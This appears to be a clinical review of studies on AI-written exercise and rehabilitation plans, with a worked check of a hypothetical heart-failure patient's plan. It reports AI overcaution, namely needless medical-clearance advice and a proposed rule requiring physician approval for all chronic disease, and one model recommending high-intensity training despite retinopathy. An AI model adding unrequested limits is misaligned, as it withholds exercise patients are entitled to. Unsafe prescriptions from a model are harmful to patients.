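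In November 2025, Choi and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the plans from three levels of prompt. The first gave minimal information, the second added international exercise guidelines and contraindications, and the third imposed a fixed format with one box for safety and another for personalisation. The team ran each combination of case and prompt five times in fresh sessions, producing 45 plans. Three experts with doctorates in sports medicine or clinical exercise science scored every plan from 1 to 5 on each of ten items. They knew that an AI had written the plans but not which prompt had been used.

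| Item (mean score out of 5) | Minimal prompt | With guidelines | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3.69 | 4.07 | 3.69 |
| Agreement with guidelines | 3.80 | 4.16 | 3.98 |
| Personalisation | 3.38 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Detail on FITT-VP | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.56 |
| Completeness | 3.58 | 3.73 | 3.93 |

Safety scores rose when the prompt included guidelines and fell back when it imposed a format, even though completeness kept rising. A neatly formatted plan with a safety section may therefore be no safer than a plain one. But the differences are small. Individual safety scores typically varied by about 0.8 around their mean, twice the gain, and Choi and colleagues did not test the changes for statistical significance.

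The best prompt also depended on the patient. The fixed format got the highest overall score in the diabetes case (3.91) and the lowest in the cancer case (3.37). The published overall means for the cancer case are slightly higher than the averages of the three experts' scores, which give 3.23 for the fixed format, but the pattern is the same either way.

The study had no human-written plans for comparison, so we don't know whether a safety score of 4.07 is better or worse than a busy physiotherapist's plans would have received from the same three experts.

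### Why the experts disagreed

The three experts hardly agreed at all about which plans were better. Choi and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the plans. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means that the scores say almost nothing about which plan is better. For a single rater, the version they used works like this, with each quantity measured as a variance:

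ICC = differences between plans ÷ (differences between plans + differences in raters' strictness + other disagreement)

Averaging three raters' scores divides the last two terms by three, so the average is more reliable than any one rater's score. The ICC of 0.139 for total scores was for the three-expert average. The equivalent for one expert is 0.139 ÷ (3 − 2 × 0.139), or about 0.05, which means that only about 5% of the variation in one expert's scores would reflect differences between the plans. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.350 to 0.482), but even the top of that range implies an ICC of only about 0.24 for a single expert.

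A low ICC does not necessarily mean that the experts judged badly. Suppose two experts score four plans. The first gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the second is stricter and gives each plan one point less. They rank the plans identically, but the single-rater ICC is 0.77 because this version of the ICC counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. Now suppose the plans are almost equally good, and the first expert gives them 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8. If the second expert again gives each plan one point less, the ICC drops to 0.03, although the two still rank the plans identically.

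Both effects probably occurred here. One model wrote all 45 plans, so their quality may not have varied much, and Expert 2's scores averaged about 0.3 points lower than the other two experts'.

Strictness alone cannot explain why the experts' scores differed. In Choi and colleagues' table, Expert 2 gave the fixed-format diabetes plans 4.34, the highest score of the three (the others gave 3.78 and 3.62), although the paper describes this expert as consistently the lowest scorer. For the fixed-format knee plans, Expert 2 gave 2.96 while the others gave 4.20 and 4.12. The experts' written comments suggest that the scores differed because some experts put strict avoidance of contraindications first, while others cared more about whether the patient could do the plan and progress.

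Feng and Wang had three raters score plans from four models and reported an ICC of 0.94. The raters had a written standard for each score, which probably helped them agree. The plans also differed far more in quality, with average totals ranging from 40 to 50 out of 60, which made agreement easier.

A colleague's general opinion of a plan is less useful to a reviewer than it seems. The reviewer is likely to get a more useful answer by asking something specific, such as whether this patient's knee can tolerate step-ups, than by asking "does this look all right to you?"

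### Scores for joint and muscle problems, and for different models

*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Generating Physical Exercise Rehabilitation Programs* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI-generated exercise plans for joint and muscle problems. The researchers asked four models 369 questions about back, neck and shoulder pain and hip and knee osteoarthritis, and collected 1,476 answers. Some questions included details of 50 real patients. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, were already old when the study appeared in August.

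Five doctors and therapists scored 123 of the answers with DISCERN, a questionnaire that rates the quality of treatment information from 16 to 80. The mean was 50.48, on the border between "fair" and "good". GPT-4o then scored all 1,476 answers, including its own. The overall mean that Fu and colleagues report, 55.60, is well within the "good" band but cannot be right, because GPT-4o put two-thirds of the answers in the "fair" band or lower. Even if every answer had the top score in its band, the mean could not exceed about 52.8.

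A bigger problem is that the human raters saw no patient information, so they could judge how well a plan was explained but not whether it suited the patient. DISCERN scores also depend on things that matter little here, such as whether sources are named. The more useful finding is that answers scored higher when the question included a diagnosis, and higher still when it included the patient's details.

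In Feng and Wang's comparison, Claude 3.7 scored highest, with 50.23 out of 60, followed by Grok-3 (47.42), GPT-4o (44.02) and DeepSeek R1 (40.30). Intensity was the weakest part of DeepSeek R1's plans, at 6.59 out of 10, and Grok-3 often failed to give specific heart-rate zones. These scores measure agreement with guidelines. They come from a single run for each invented patient, so a second run might have produced different gaps between the models.

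### Tests of models released in 2026

*MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 809 fitness coaching questions. Overall scores ranged from 0.875 to 0.943 out of 1. Every model got all its scored single-choice questions right, so basic knowledge is no longer the main problem. Scores for open-ended tasks, which include writing plans, were lower, from 0.812 to 0.917.

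The overall ranking, which put GPT-6 last, behind the older GPT-5.2, deserves little weight. Three AI judges marked the open-ended answers, and one of them was GPT-5.2. When the researchers repeated the marking, the same judge's average moved by 0.09 to 0.21, more than the gap between the best and worst models. The judges also matched the human experts' reference on only 62% to 76% of the criteria. The users were people seeking fitness coaching, not patients, and many of the authors work for Keep, a fitness company.

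*A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (Li, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) is a better guide for clinicians. It uses real health records and activity-tracker data from 400 Americans, 300 with cancer and 100 with stroke. With prompting alone, 75.8% of the plans from Qwen3.5-9B, a small 2026 model, met all the safety constraints drawn from the patient's record. The figure rose to 98.5% when the same model was part of a system that looked up guidelines and used fixed rules to correct the finished plan.

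An AI judge produced both of those figures. Clinicians who read 80 of the full system's plans were much less impressed. They judged the activities free from safety concerns in 51 plans, partly free in 27 and not free in two. They accepted 37 plans as written, accepted 35 with changes and rejected eight, so more than half needed some work even though the system had built-in safety checks. In 12 of the 48 stroke plans, the clinician did not expect the exercise to be effective, while no cancer plan got that verdict.

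These are the best available figures for how often a reviewer might need to step in, but they are rough. Only one clinician read each plan, and another might have accepted different ones. Patients' goals and equipment were simulated. Qwen3.5-9B is also far smaller than the leading models, which might leave out less.

### What the plans get right

Most AI plans are orderly and broadly follow guidelines, and many are safe as written. In *Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation* (2026), a DeepSeek model wrote 30-day programmes for five invented heart patients. The programmes included warm-ups, cool-downs, effort or heart-rate targets and gradual progression. Experts rated them 5.0 on average for safety and 4.5 for agreement with guidelines, and found no clearly unsafe advice. However, five patients are too few to reliably reveal an error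 that occurs in one plan in 20, and the invented patients had complete records, which real patients may not have.

Models also do well at short explanations. Bayala, Ouedraogo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of AI-generated exercise awareness messages for older adults*, asked three models for messages of up to 150 words on 13 chronic conditions. Two doctors found no invented facts in the messages, and every model's average safety score was above 4 out of 5. The messages were written at about a US tenth- or eleventh-grade reading level, which is too high for many patients, so a clinician who wants a handout should ask for simpler language.

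AI outperformed people in some of the studies that He and colleagues reviewed. In one, 16 experts rated GPT-4's plans for people with a history of injury above those written by personal trainers. In another, GPT-4 wrote better short messages prompting cardiac rehabilitation patients to exercise than either laypeople or health professionals did. Both studies compared written material, and their results support the suspicion that some of the human advantage in the training trials came from coaching.

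### Errors to expect

The examples below use the 60-year-old with type 2 diabetes from the walking plan. They are illustrations, not outputs from a particular model.

| Error | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | Hard intervals for a patient with severe retinopathy |
| Excess caution | Chair exercises only, though the patient walks without difficulty |
| Vague dose | "Walk regularly at a comfortable pace" |
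| Poor progression | 20 minutes in week one and 60 in week three, or 20 minutes for ever |
| Variation between runs | 20 minutes today and 40 tomorrow, from the same request |
| Missing parts | No strength exercise at all |

Unsafe advice is the most serious error. Examples from He and colleagues include high-intensity intervals for a patient with diabetic retinopathy, and starting loads and heart rates that were too high for an obese beginner. They distinguish between a model that lacks information about a contraindication and one that has it but fails to apply it when writing the plan. The second failure is easier to miss because the plan may correctly name the patient's condition in its first paragraph, then list exercises unsuited to it.

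Warnings in an AI-generated exercise plan don't show that the exercises are safe, because a model may add them to nearly every plan it writes. In Lee's *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 360 plans for six cases. Almost every plan included contraindications, precautions, monitoring advice and warnings, and all three models averaged at least 3.93 out of 4 for including them.

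Excess caution is less alarming but can leave a patient with exercise that does little good. In *Comprehensiveness, Accuracy, and Readability of Exercise Recommendations Provided by an AI-Based Chatbot*, Zaleski (2024) tested ChatGPT in early 2023 on 26 groups, most of them people with medical conditions. Of the 15 errors, eight concerned advice to get medical clearance before exercising, often for people who did not need it. Missing screening, however, counts as a safety flaw for He and colleagues, so advice to see a doctor can be essential for one patient and an error for another. Newer systems can still set the dose too low. In 14 reviews from the study of cancer and stroke plans by Li, Lin and colleagues, clinicians questioned how well the starting dose matched the patient's measured activity, and one complained that it was too low for someone already fairly active.

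AI-generated plans usually used to give vague doses. Zaleski found that ChatGPT gave a full frequency for only two of the 26 groups and a full volume for none, though the prompt asked for little more than "exercise recommendations" for each group. Current models usually fill in all six parts of FITT-VP when asked, and the remaining vagueness is mostly in strength exercise. For one patient case in Lee's study, 17 of Gemini's 20 plans gave too little information to classify the intensity of the strength work. The clinicians who read the cancer and stroke plans made a similar complaint in 13 reviews, and one noted that there were no specific exercises, sets or repetitions. A reviewer short of time should read the strength section first.

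AI-generated exercise plans can progress too quickly or too little. In one early study in He and colleagues' review, ten endurance coaches judged running plans from ChatGPT, and even the best plan progressed too quickly. Feng and Wang found that plans from GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had inadequate long-term progression, although Claude 3.7 scored 8.46 out of 10 on that measure. Model choice matters, but those models are now old, and nobody has shown which current one handles progression best.

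In 19 of the 55 reviews with comments on the cancer and stroke plans, the clinician said the plan lacked a kind of exercise that guidelines recommend, such as strength work in a plan that was all aerobic. In another 19, the clinician said the plan did not fully reflect the patient's equipment or stated goal. For example, one plan prescribed a recumbent cycle that the patient did not have. These were the two most common complaints. Omissions are hard to spot because everything in the plan may be correct, so a reviewer needs to decide what the plan should contain before reading it.

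Someone who sees only one AI-generated plan can't tell how much the advice would vary between runs. In *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, Lee (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 20 plans for each of six cases. The plans for each case were similar in overall meaning, but key numbers, including intensity, varied.

In the three-model study, Lee set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero. GPT-4.1 still never produced the same text twice in 120 plans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84 distinct texts and Gemini 33, with two different plans in 20 attempts for the woman with knee osteoarthritis. Lee worries that such repetition could mean a model is not personalising its plans, but the study did not test what happens when the patient's details change. The 20 requests were identical, so a clinician would arguably want the same plan each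 time.

Lee's similarity measure compares the overall meaning of two texts, so plans that differ only in prescribing 20 or 40 minutes would probably score as almost the same. But a reviewer most needs consistency in the dose. For a high-risk patient, it is worth running the request two or three times in new conversations and comparing the doses. If they differ, the reviewer should not rely on any of them and should set the dose from the patient's own assessment. Matching doses still need checking, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

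## Checking the plan against the diagnosis

Reviewers should check a plan against the diagnosis before anything else, because a plan that is unsafe for the condition needs changing however well it suits the patient's fitness or goals. The check has five steps, and the later ones rely on facts that the earlier ones establish:

1. Confirm the diagnosis, and find out what information the model had.
2. Look for conditions, medicines, operations and test results missing from that information.
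3. Ask about warning signs that call for a medical assessment before exercise.
4. Apply the absolute and relative contraindications.
5. Reconcile the advice if the patient has more than one condition.

A hypothetical 64-year-old woman has stable heart failure and knee osteoarthritis, and takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Her heart rate is 58 beats a minute at rest and peaked at 112 in a recent maximal-effort exercise test on her usual medication. An AI-generated plan sets her training range at 60–80% of her maximum heart rate, estimated as 220 minus her age. This gives a maximum of 156 and a range of 94 to 125. The top of that range is 13 beats a minute above her measured peak.

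### Facts missing from the request

The diagnosis in a request to a chatbot may be out of date or too broad. "Heart failure" covers both this patient and someone who left hospital last week after their condition suddenly worsened, and the two need very different plans. The reviewer should compare the request with the medical record, then ask the patient about anything that appears in only one of them.

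Some omissions from a plan matter more than others. Insulin and sulfonylureas, a group of diabetes tablets, can cause low blood glucose during exercise, so a plan for a patient who takes either needs to address that risk. After heart bypass surgery, strength work for the arms has to wait until the breastbone is stable. An exercise test may show that the heart muscle runs short of oxygen above a certain heart rate. A European consensus statement, *Exercise prescription in patients with different combinations of cardiovascular disease risk factors* (Hansen, Niebauer and colleagues, 2018), advises keeping exercise below that heart rate unless the patient has had treatment to restore the blood supply.

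A pacemaker can make a heart-rate target meaningless. As *Cardiopulmonary Exercise Testing in Patients with Cardiac Pacemakers* (2026) explains, the device may set both the resting rate and the fastest rate the heart can reach. Someone whose pacemaker has an upper limit of 120 beats per minute can't reach a target of about 128, which is 85% of an age-predicted maximum of 150. In one group of 292 patients with pacemakers, researchers could not determine the natural resting heart rate for 46 patients.

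The beta-blocker and the test result matter most for the invented patient. Hansen and colleagues advise using an exercise test to set intensity for people on beta-blockers, because these drugs change how heart rate responds to effort. She has already had the test, so the reviewer only needs to confirm that her dose has not changed since.

### Recalculating the heart rate range

Heart rate reserve gives a range based on her own test:

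target = rest + fraction × (peak − rest)

Her reserve is 112 − 58 = 54 beats. Her target is 58 + 0.40 × 54, or about 80, at 40% and 58 + 0.70 × 54, or about 96, at 70%. The AI plan's range starts at 94, which is almost the upper limit of her range.

The formula helps only if the peak heart rate is measured. With the age-predicted peak of 156 instead of the measured 112, the same fractions give a range of 97 to 127, which is slightly worse than the AI plan. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to "use heart rate reserve instead" may get this range.

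| Method | Her range (beats a minute) |
|---|---|
| 60–80% of 220 minus age (the AI plan) | 94–125 |
| 40–70% of reserve, age-predicted peak | 97–127 |
| 40–70% of reserve, measured peak | 80–96 |
| 40–59% of reserve, measured peak | 80–90 |
| 55–74% of measured peak | 62–83 |

Current guidance supports exercise for her but allows some flexibility in the exact numbers. The 2026 heart-failure guideline from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) recommends personalised exercise training, as part of cardiac rehabilitation, for all stable patients without specific contraindications, according to Guideline Central's summary (2026).

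Komici and colleagues prefer to set intensity using a cardiopulmonary exercise test, which measures the patient's breath as well as their heart rate. The target range lies between two ventilatory thresholds, the points at which breathing speeds up disproportionately as effort rises. If her thresholds weren't measured, the reviewer has to use a percentage instead. *Exercise intensity prescription in cardiovascular rehabilitation* sets out a 2023 Australian and New Zealand position statement that defines moderate effort as 40–69% of heart rate reserve, which nearly matches the 80 to 96 calculated above. The narrower definition of 40–59% would cap her heart rate at 90. A cautious reviewer could start her at 80 to 90 and raise the limit to 96 later.

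The position statement also defines moderate effort as 55–74% of peak heart rate. For this patient that means 62 to 83 beats per minute, which barely overlaps with the range calculated from her heart rate reserve, and 62 is only four beats above her resting rate. The two definitions give such different ranges because her peak is so low that her resting rate is more than half of it.

A study of 225 people with chronic heart failure, *Non-invasive prediction of the first ventilatory threshold in Chinese patients* (2026), suggests that the higher range is the better guess. About three-quarters of the patients reached the first threshold at 70–90% of their peak heart rate, or 78 to 101 for her. Only 7% reached it within the 55–70% of peak that the study attributes to the ACSM. Many patients who follow a percentage of peak may therefore be working too lightly to gain much. But the thresholds varied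 so widely that no percentage can reliably predict hers.

A rougher method gives a similar answer. *Reliability of Resting Heart Rate-based Target Heart Rate for Exercise Prescription* found that resting rate plus 25 came closest to the measured target, with or without beta-blockers. That would make her target 83 beats per minute. The study covered men who had had a heart attack, not women with heart failure, so this is only a rough check.

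The AI plan's upper limit of 125 beats per minute is too high even for hard exercise. Komici and colleagues cap high-intensity intervals in heart failure at 95% of peak heart rate, which is 106 for her, and reserve them for stable patients who have already tolerated two to four weeks of moderate training. In one trial they cite, 51% of patients with a weakened heart muscle exercised below their prescribed interval targets. A patient aiming for 125 would keep pushing towards a heart rate she can't reach, and might blame herself for missing it.

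Her low peak heart rate also needs an explanation. Her heart rate rose by 54 beats per minute in the test, about 55% of the 98 that the age formula predicts. In *Guidelines in Transition*, a set of slides on the ACSM's twelfth edition, Massey classes a rise as abnormal if it is less than 80% of that expected for the effort. The beta-blocker probably explains the small rise, but the reviewer should check that whoever supervised the test agreed.

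### Warning signs and medical clearance

Before applying any of these numbers, the reviewer should ask what symptoms the patient has now, because the plan can't account for symptoms that began after it was generated. Chest pain or discomfort, unusual breathlessness and dizziness all need medical assessment before exercise. In patients with heart failure, rapid weight gain and new leg swelling also need assessment first, because they can mean that fluid is building up. A hot, red, suddenly swollen knee needs assessment before anyone treats it as ordinary osteoarthritis.

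The ACSM's screening method considers how active the person already is, whether they have symptoms or known cardiovascular, metabolic or kidney disease, and how hard they intend to exercise. It dates from *Updating ACSM's Recommendations for Exercise Preparticipation Health Screening* (Riebe, Franklin and colleagues, 2015), which noted that the guidelines at the time could lead to too many referrals to doctors. The ACSM names that revision as an example of a major change and found no comparable change to professional practice in the twelfth edition of its guidelines, so a reviewer who learned the 2015 method can still rely on it.

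The invented patient has known heart disease, so under this method she needs medical clearance before starting even moderate exercise if she is inactive. If she already exercises regularly without symptoms, she can continue at moderate intensity without new clearance, but should get it before starting vigorous exercise.

AI-generated plans often leave out necessary advice to see a doctor. For *ChatGPT-4o-Generated Exercise Plans for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2025), Akrimi, Schwensfeier and colleagues generated nine 12-week plans in September 2024, using three prompts for each of three fictional patients. Three of the researchers rated the plans and gave eight of them the lowest mark for advice on a medical check-up. The one plan with good advice was for a moderately fit woman of 35 with no complications. All six plans for the other two patients got the lowest mark, though one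 patient had high blood pressure and a body mass index of 45, and the other had serious eye disease and feet at risk of ulcers.

Requiring everyone to get medical clearance is also a mistake. *Toward autonomous artificial intelligence agents in sports science* (2026) proposes a framework for AI systems that prescribe exercise, under which anyone with a diagnosed chronic disease needs a physician's approval. A man with type 2 diabetes who has walked briskly for half an hour on most days for years, without symptoms, might ask such a system for a new walking plan. He would need a doctor's approval to do what he already does. If he stops walking during a two-month wait for the appointment, the rule will have made him less healthy.

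Tests can also delay exercise. Hansen and colleagues advise against routine cardiopulmonary exercise tests for people with type 2 diabetes who have no symptoms and want to do low-to-moderate exercise, unless someone needs the detailed results to plan the exercise. ACE welcomed the ACSM's revision because it removed unnecessary barriers to activity and let more clients start without first visiting a doctor.

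A long list of diagnoses can lead a cautious model or clinician to recommend hardly any exercise. The ESC published its *2026 Pocket Guidelines on Cardiac Rehabilitation* in August, and Guideline Central (2026) reports that the society does not consider frailty or additional conditions reasons to withhold rehabilitation. The invented patient's exercise should be chosen carefully because of her knee, but the knee is not a reason to withhold it.

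If a plan includes the usual advice to consult a doctor, the reviewer should work out what the doctor would need to answer. For the invented patient, the questions might be whether her heart failure is still stable and whether her beta-blocker dose has changed. She can start if her cardiologist answered both last week. If nobody has answered them, the reviewer should send them to the cardiologist, because they are easier to answer than a general request for clearance.

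### Contraindications and the retinopathy case

If the facts are complete and the patient has no warning signs, the reviewer can compare each exercise with the contraindications. Unstable angina, which is chest pain from heart disease that comes on at rest or is getting worse, rules out exercise training until doctors have treated it. Most contraindications are narrower and rule out a particular exercise, a level of effort or a session on a particular day. The limits below come from Hansen and colleagues' statement, except the one on heart failure, which comes from Komici and colleagues.

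| Finding | What to avoid or postpone |
|---|---|
| Retinopathy in type 2 diabetes | Effort above 75% of peak oxygen uptake, jumping, and holding the breath while straining |
| Open foot ulcer | Weight-bearing exercise |
| Resting systolic blood pressure above 160 mmHg | High-intensity exercise, until treatment lowers it |
| Low blood glucose episode in the past 24 hours | The session |
| Blood glucose above 300 mg/dL in type 2 diabetes | High-intensity exercise; all exercise if ketones are also present |
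| Heart failure that worsened in the past six weeks | High-intensity intervals |

The third patient in Akrimi and colleagues' study shows how a plan can break one of these limits. He was a fictional 65-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and proliferative retinopathy who took insulin and metformin, did no exercise and liked cycling. ChatGPT-4o recommended high-intensity training for him.

In proliferative retinopathy, fragile new blood vessels grow on the retina. Hard exercise and straining with the breath held both raise blood pressure. A vessel may then bleed into the gel that fills the eye, or the retina may detach, and either can blind the patient.

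The prompts almost certainly included his retinopathy, because Akrimi and colleagues put each patient's details into all three, and his details listed it. For avoiding contraindications, his plans scored low with the first prompt, moderate with the second and strong with the third. The first prompt only requested a plan tailored to him, while the other two included an instruction to consider contraindications. ChatGPT-4o therefore seems to have been able to connect retinopathy with a limit on intensity, but did not apply the limit without that instruction.

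That explanation is likely but not certain, because Akrimi and colleagues generated only one plan from each prompt for each patient. Running the prompts again might have produced a safe plan from the first or an unsafe one from the third.

The reviewer's next step depends on the cause of the error. If the request left out the retinopathy, adding it and generating a new plan may solve the problem. If the request included it and the model still recommended hard intervals, a new plan could repeat the mistake in a less obvious place, such as a "challenge week" near the end. The reviewer should then check every session against the limit or set the intensity themselves.

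A plan without the hazard can still have other faults. The plan from the third prompt scored well on contraindications, but its advice about a check-up was inadequate, and it fell short of the recommended kinds and amounts of exercise. None of this patient's three plans included balance exercises, which the American Diabetes Association recommends for older adults with diabetes.

Guidelines can disagree about the same hazard. Hansen and colleagues exclude only certain kinds of exercise for type 2 diabetes with retinopathy, but they treat exercise training itself as contraindicated for type 1 diabetes with severe retinopathy, even though the danger to the eye is much the same in both. For a patient with severe retinopathy, an eye specialist's opinion on that patient's retina is a better guide than either rule.

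### Reconciling advice for several conditions

Most guidelines cover one disease at a time, but many patients have several. To address this problem, a European working group that includes Hansen and colleagues built a rule-based digital tool called EXPERT (Exercise Prescription in Everyday Practice and Rehabilitative Training). Its rules cover ten cardiovascular diseases, five risk factors and three other common conditions, and take account of fitness, common heart medicines and problems during exercise tests.

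EXPERT starts from a general recommendation of 150 minutes a week of low-to-moderate aerobic exercise, spread over three to five days, for at least 12 weeks. It then adjusts each part for the patient. One of Hansen and colleagues' examples is an obese 61-year-old man who takes a statin, a beta-blocker and an ACE inhibitor. For obesity, the tool raises the total to more than 250 minutes a week. Because he takes a statin, it classes him as having abnormal blood fats, adds strength training and extends the programme to 40 weeks. Because he takes the other two drugs, it classes him as having high blood pressure, raises the frequency to at least five days a week and adds handgrip exercises.

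Inferring a diagnosis from a medicine is risky. Beta-blockers and ACE inhibitors also treat heart failure, so the same inference could lead to a wrong diagnosis of high blood pressure for the invented patient. In another example, the tool classes a 38-year-old woman as diabetic because she takes metformin, which doctors also prescribe for polycystic ovary syndrome. A language model could make the same mistake with a list of medicines, which is another reason to confirm the diagnosis first.

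Even expert-written rules can conflict when a tool combines them. Hansen, Rovelo Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Do clinicians prescribe exercise similarly in patients with different cardiovascular diseases?*, ran the EXPERT tool on five invented patients. One was a 65-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes whose heart muscle ran short of oxygen above 87 beats a minute. The tool gave her a safe range of 71 to 80, but it also advised ending sessions with high-intensity exercise to prevent low blood glucose afterwards. If high intensity means 70–85% of her heart rate reserve, her heart rate would reach 86 to 93, probably past her threshold. The high-intensity advice makes sense for her diabetes but is unsafe for her heart disease.

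Reviewers can avoid this by applying every prohibition before considering any benefit. The woman with type 1 diabetes has to stay below 87, so she needs a different way to prevent low blood glucose, such as eating carbohydrate or adjusting her insulin with specialist advice. For the invented patient with heart failure, the heart limits the intensity of exercise and the knee limits the type. Cycling at 80 to 96 beats a minute stays within both limits.

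Sometimes a second condition reverses the advice for the first. Hansen and colleagues prefer walking, stepping, rowing and cross-training for patients with obesity, and limit cycling to a warm-up of five to ten minutes. But they consider cycling an ideal way to start if the patient also has arthritis of the knee or hip. A model told only about the obesity could follow the standard advice and still choose the wrong exercise.

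*Development of a Novel Clinical Decision Support System for Exercise Prescription* describes P3-EX, a tool like EXPERT that builds on the ACSM's screening method and is for patients with several cardiovascular risk factors. Its developers tried it in a university course whose students included physicians and physical therapists. This shows that people can use the tool, but not that patients do better with it.

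### How much clinicians' prescriptions vary

Experienced clinicians disagree a great deal about what to prescribe, so asking a colleague may not settle a reviewer's doubts about a plan. Hansen, Rovelo Ruiz and colleagues asked 53 clinicians in nine European countries to prescribe exercise for the same five patient cases. About two-thirds were cardiologists, and the group's median experience was ten years. Across all five cases, the median prescription was four 45-minute sessions a week for 12 weeks, at 83% of peak heart rate. For programme length, the middle half of the answers spanned 18 weeks, which is longer than the median programme. Clinicians included strength training in 78% of their prescriptions.

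One of the five, a 70-year-old man with heart failure who was on a beta-blocker, closely resembles the invented patient. His resting heart rate was 52 beats a minute and his measured peak was 112. EXPERT's target range for him was 76 to 87. The clinicians' median was 76% of peak, or about 85, which is within that range. However, the middle half of their answers spanned about 19 beats a minute.

The surveyed clinicians' prescriptions differed significantly from EXPERT's. But the median heart rate they prescribed, converted to beats a minute, was within EXPERT's range for three of the four patients for whom it gave a numerical range. The gaps were larger in frequency and duration, where EXPERT prescribed five days a week in every case and at least 40 weeks in four of the five. Hansen, Rovelo Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that clinics may be unable to offer such long programmes, partly because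 of reimbursement rules. They also accept that EXPERT has not been proven to be a gold standard. Some of the clinicians surveyed belonged to the group that built it.

EXPERT's recommendations have changed since then. *Exercise prescription by physiotherapists to patients with cardiovascular disease* (Hansen, Marinus and colleagues, 2023) used two patients almost identical to those in the earlier survey, with the same heart rates but six years older. The tool recommended exercise seven days a week instead of five, and its upper heart rate limits had risen from about 59% of heart rate reserve to about 69%. For the invented patient, that would raise the top of the range from 90 to 95 beats per minute.

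A plan is not wrong just because it differs from what a colleague or a trusted tool would prescribe. For the invented patient, upper limits of 90 and 96 are both defensible, but 125 is not, because it conflicts with her test result.

Training can make clinicians' prescriptions more alike. In the 2023 study, Belgian physiotherapists spent a month practising on EXPERT's imaginary cases. Their agreement with the tool rose from 91 points out of 180 to 127, according to the abstract, or from 94 to 133, according to the results section. But only 23 of the 47 who enrolled finished, there was no comparison group, and the test used the same three cases before and after. The physiotherapists were also scored against the tool they had trained on, and no patient followed any of the prescriptions. Software may also have less effect in a working clinic than in a training exercise. Hansen, Marinus and colleagues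 cite a study of ten Dutch rehabilitation centres where guideline-based software raised the share of actual programmes that matched the recommended ones only from 60% to 62%.

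## Checking the plan against what the patient can tolerate

A reviewer can learn from a diagnosis which exercise is dangerous, but not how much safe exercise the patient can recover from. The hypothetical patient with heart failure and knee osteoarthritis could cycle at a heart rate of 80 to 90 beats a minute without breaking any guideline, but 25 minutes of it might be too much for her knee, or too little to improve her fitness.

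To find out what the patient can tolerate, the reviewer measures what she can do now, sets a starting dose of exercise within that, watches the first session and asks how she felt the next day. The reviewer then raises, keeps or lowers the dose based on her response.

Her AI plan includes none of this. It starts with three 20-minute sessions a week and increases to five 40-minute sessions a week by week four.

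### Baseline tests and the starting dose

In the six-minute walk test, the patient walks as far as she can in six minutes. *Exercise intensity prescription in cardiovascular rehabilitation* lists the Australian and New Zealand position statement as setting moderate walking at 80% of her average speed in the test. If she covers 360 metres, her average is 60 metres a minute, so she should train at 48 metres a minute, or about 2.9 km/h. Several other guidelines in that review use the test only to assess patients, not to set a dose. The result doesn't convert into a cycling dose, so she also needs a trial on the bike. Repeating the walk after six weeks will help show whether the training is working.

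A chair-rise test counts how many times the patient can stand up from a chair in 30 seconds with her arms folded. It gives a rough measure of leg strength, and the reviewer can see whether she favours one knee. If a knee starts to hurt at the eighth rise, three sets of 15 squats are too much for the first day.

A repetition test sets the load for strength exercises. A 12-repetition maximum is a weight that someone can lift 12 times but not 13. Bryld, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), in *Training load and pain response during progressive resistance training*, followed 55 people with severe hip osteoarthritis who started at that load and moved to a 10-repetition maximum in week three and an 8-repetition maximum in week seven. Each patient worked to muscle failure under the supervision of a physiotherapist, who raised the weight if the patient managed at least two repetitions more than planned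 and lowered it if they managed fewer than eight. Someone with heart failure who trains alone should probably stop a few repetitions short of failure and avoid holding their breath.

Suppose the invented patient cycles for 20 minutes while the reviewer watches. Her heart rate settles at 86 beats per minute, and she can talk in full sentences. Her knee pain rises from its usual 2 out of 10 to 4, then returns to 2 by the next morning. The first week of the AI plan is therefore a reasonable place to start.

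### Perceived exertion and the talk test

A rating of perceived exertion is a number the patient gives for how hard she feels she is working. Most of the cardiac guidelines that give a figure put moderate effort at or near 12 to 13 on the original Borg scale, which runs from 6 to 20. The Japanese guideline uses 11 to 13 for heart failure.

Many plans use a shorter scale that ends at 10, and guidelines agree less about its ranges. The Australian and New Zealand statement calls 4 to 6 moderate, while the Brazilian guideline calls 2 to 4 moderate. A plan that asks for "effort 6" without naming the scale could mean no exertion at all on the longer scale or the top of the moderate range on the shorter one, so the reviewer should add the scale and explain it to the patient.

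Perceived exertion is especially useful when a beta-blocker holds down a patient's heart rate. *Effect of β-blockade on measures and reproducibility of heart rate, oxygen uptake* cites training studies in which people who paced themselves by effort gained about as much fitness as people who followed a target heart rate. The invented patient can use both effort and heart rate because she took her exercise test on her usual dose. If her heart rate is 85 but she rates the effort at 16, she should slow down, and the reviewer should find out why it feels so hard.

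The talk test is simpler still. In the usual version, the patient recites about 30 words towards the end of each stage of exercise and says whether she can speak comfortably. *Application and Measurement Properties of the Talk Test in Cardiopulmonary Patients* (Vieira, Martins and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies covering just over 400 people, most with heart disease and 60 with a previous stroke. On average, the last stage at which patients could speak comfortably matched the first ventilatory threshold, which is about where moderate exercise begins.

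The match is much looser for individuals. In one study of 20 cardiac patients, the correlation between heart rate at the last comfortable stage and heart rate at the threshold was only 0.38. In another study, 16 of 19 people with narrowed heart arteries reached their last comfortable stage before the heart muscle ran short of oxygen, but three did not. Comfortable speech is a good everyday check on pace, but it can't replace a heart-rate limit from an exercise test.

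### Pain limits and the next day

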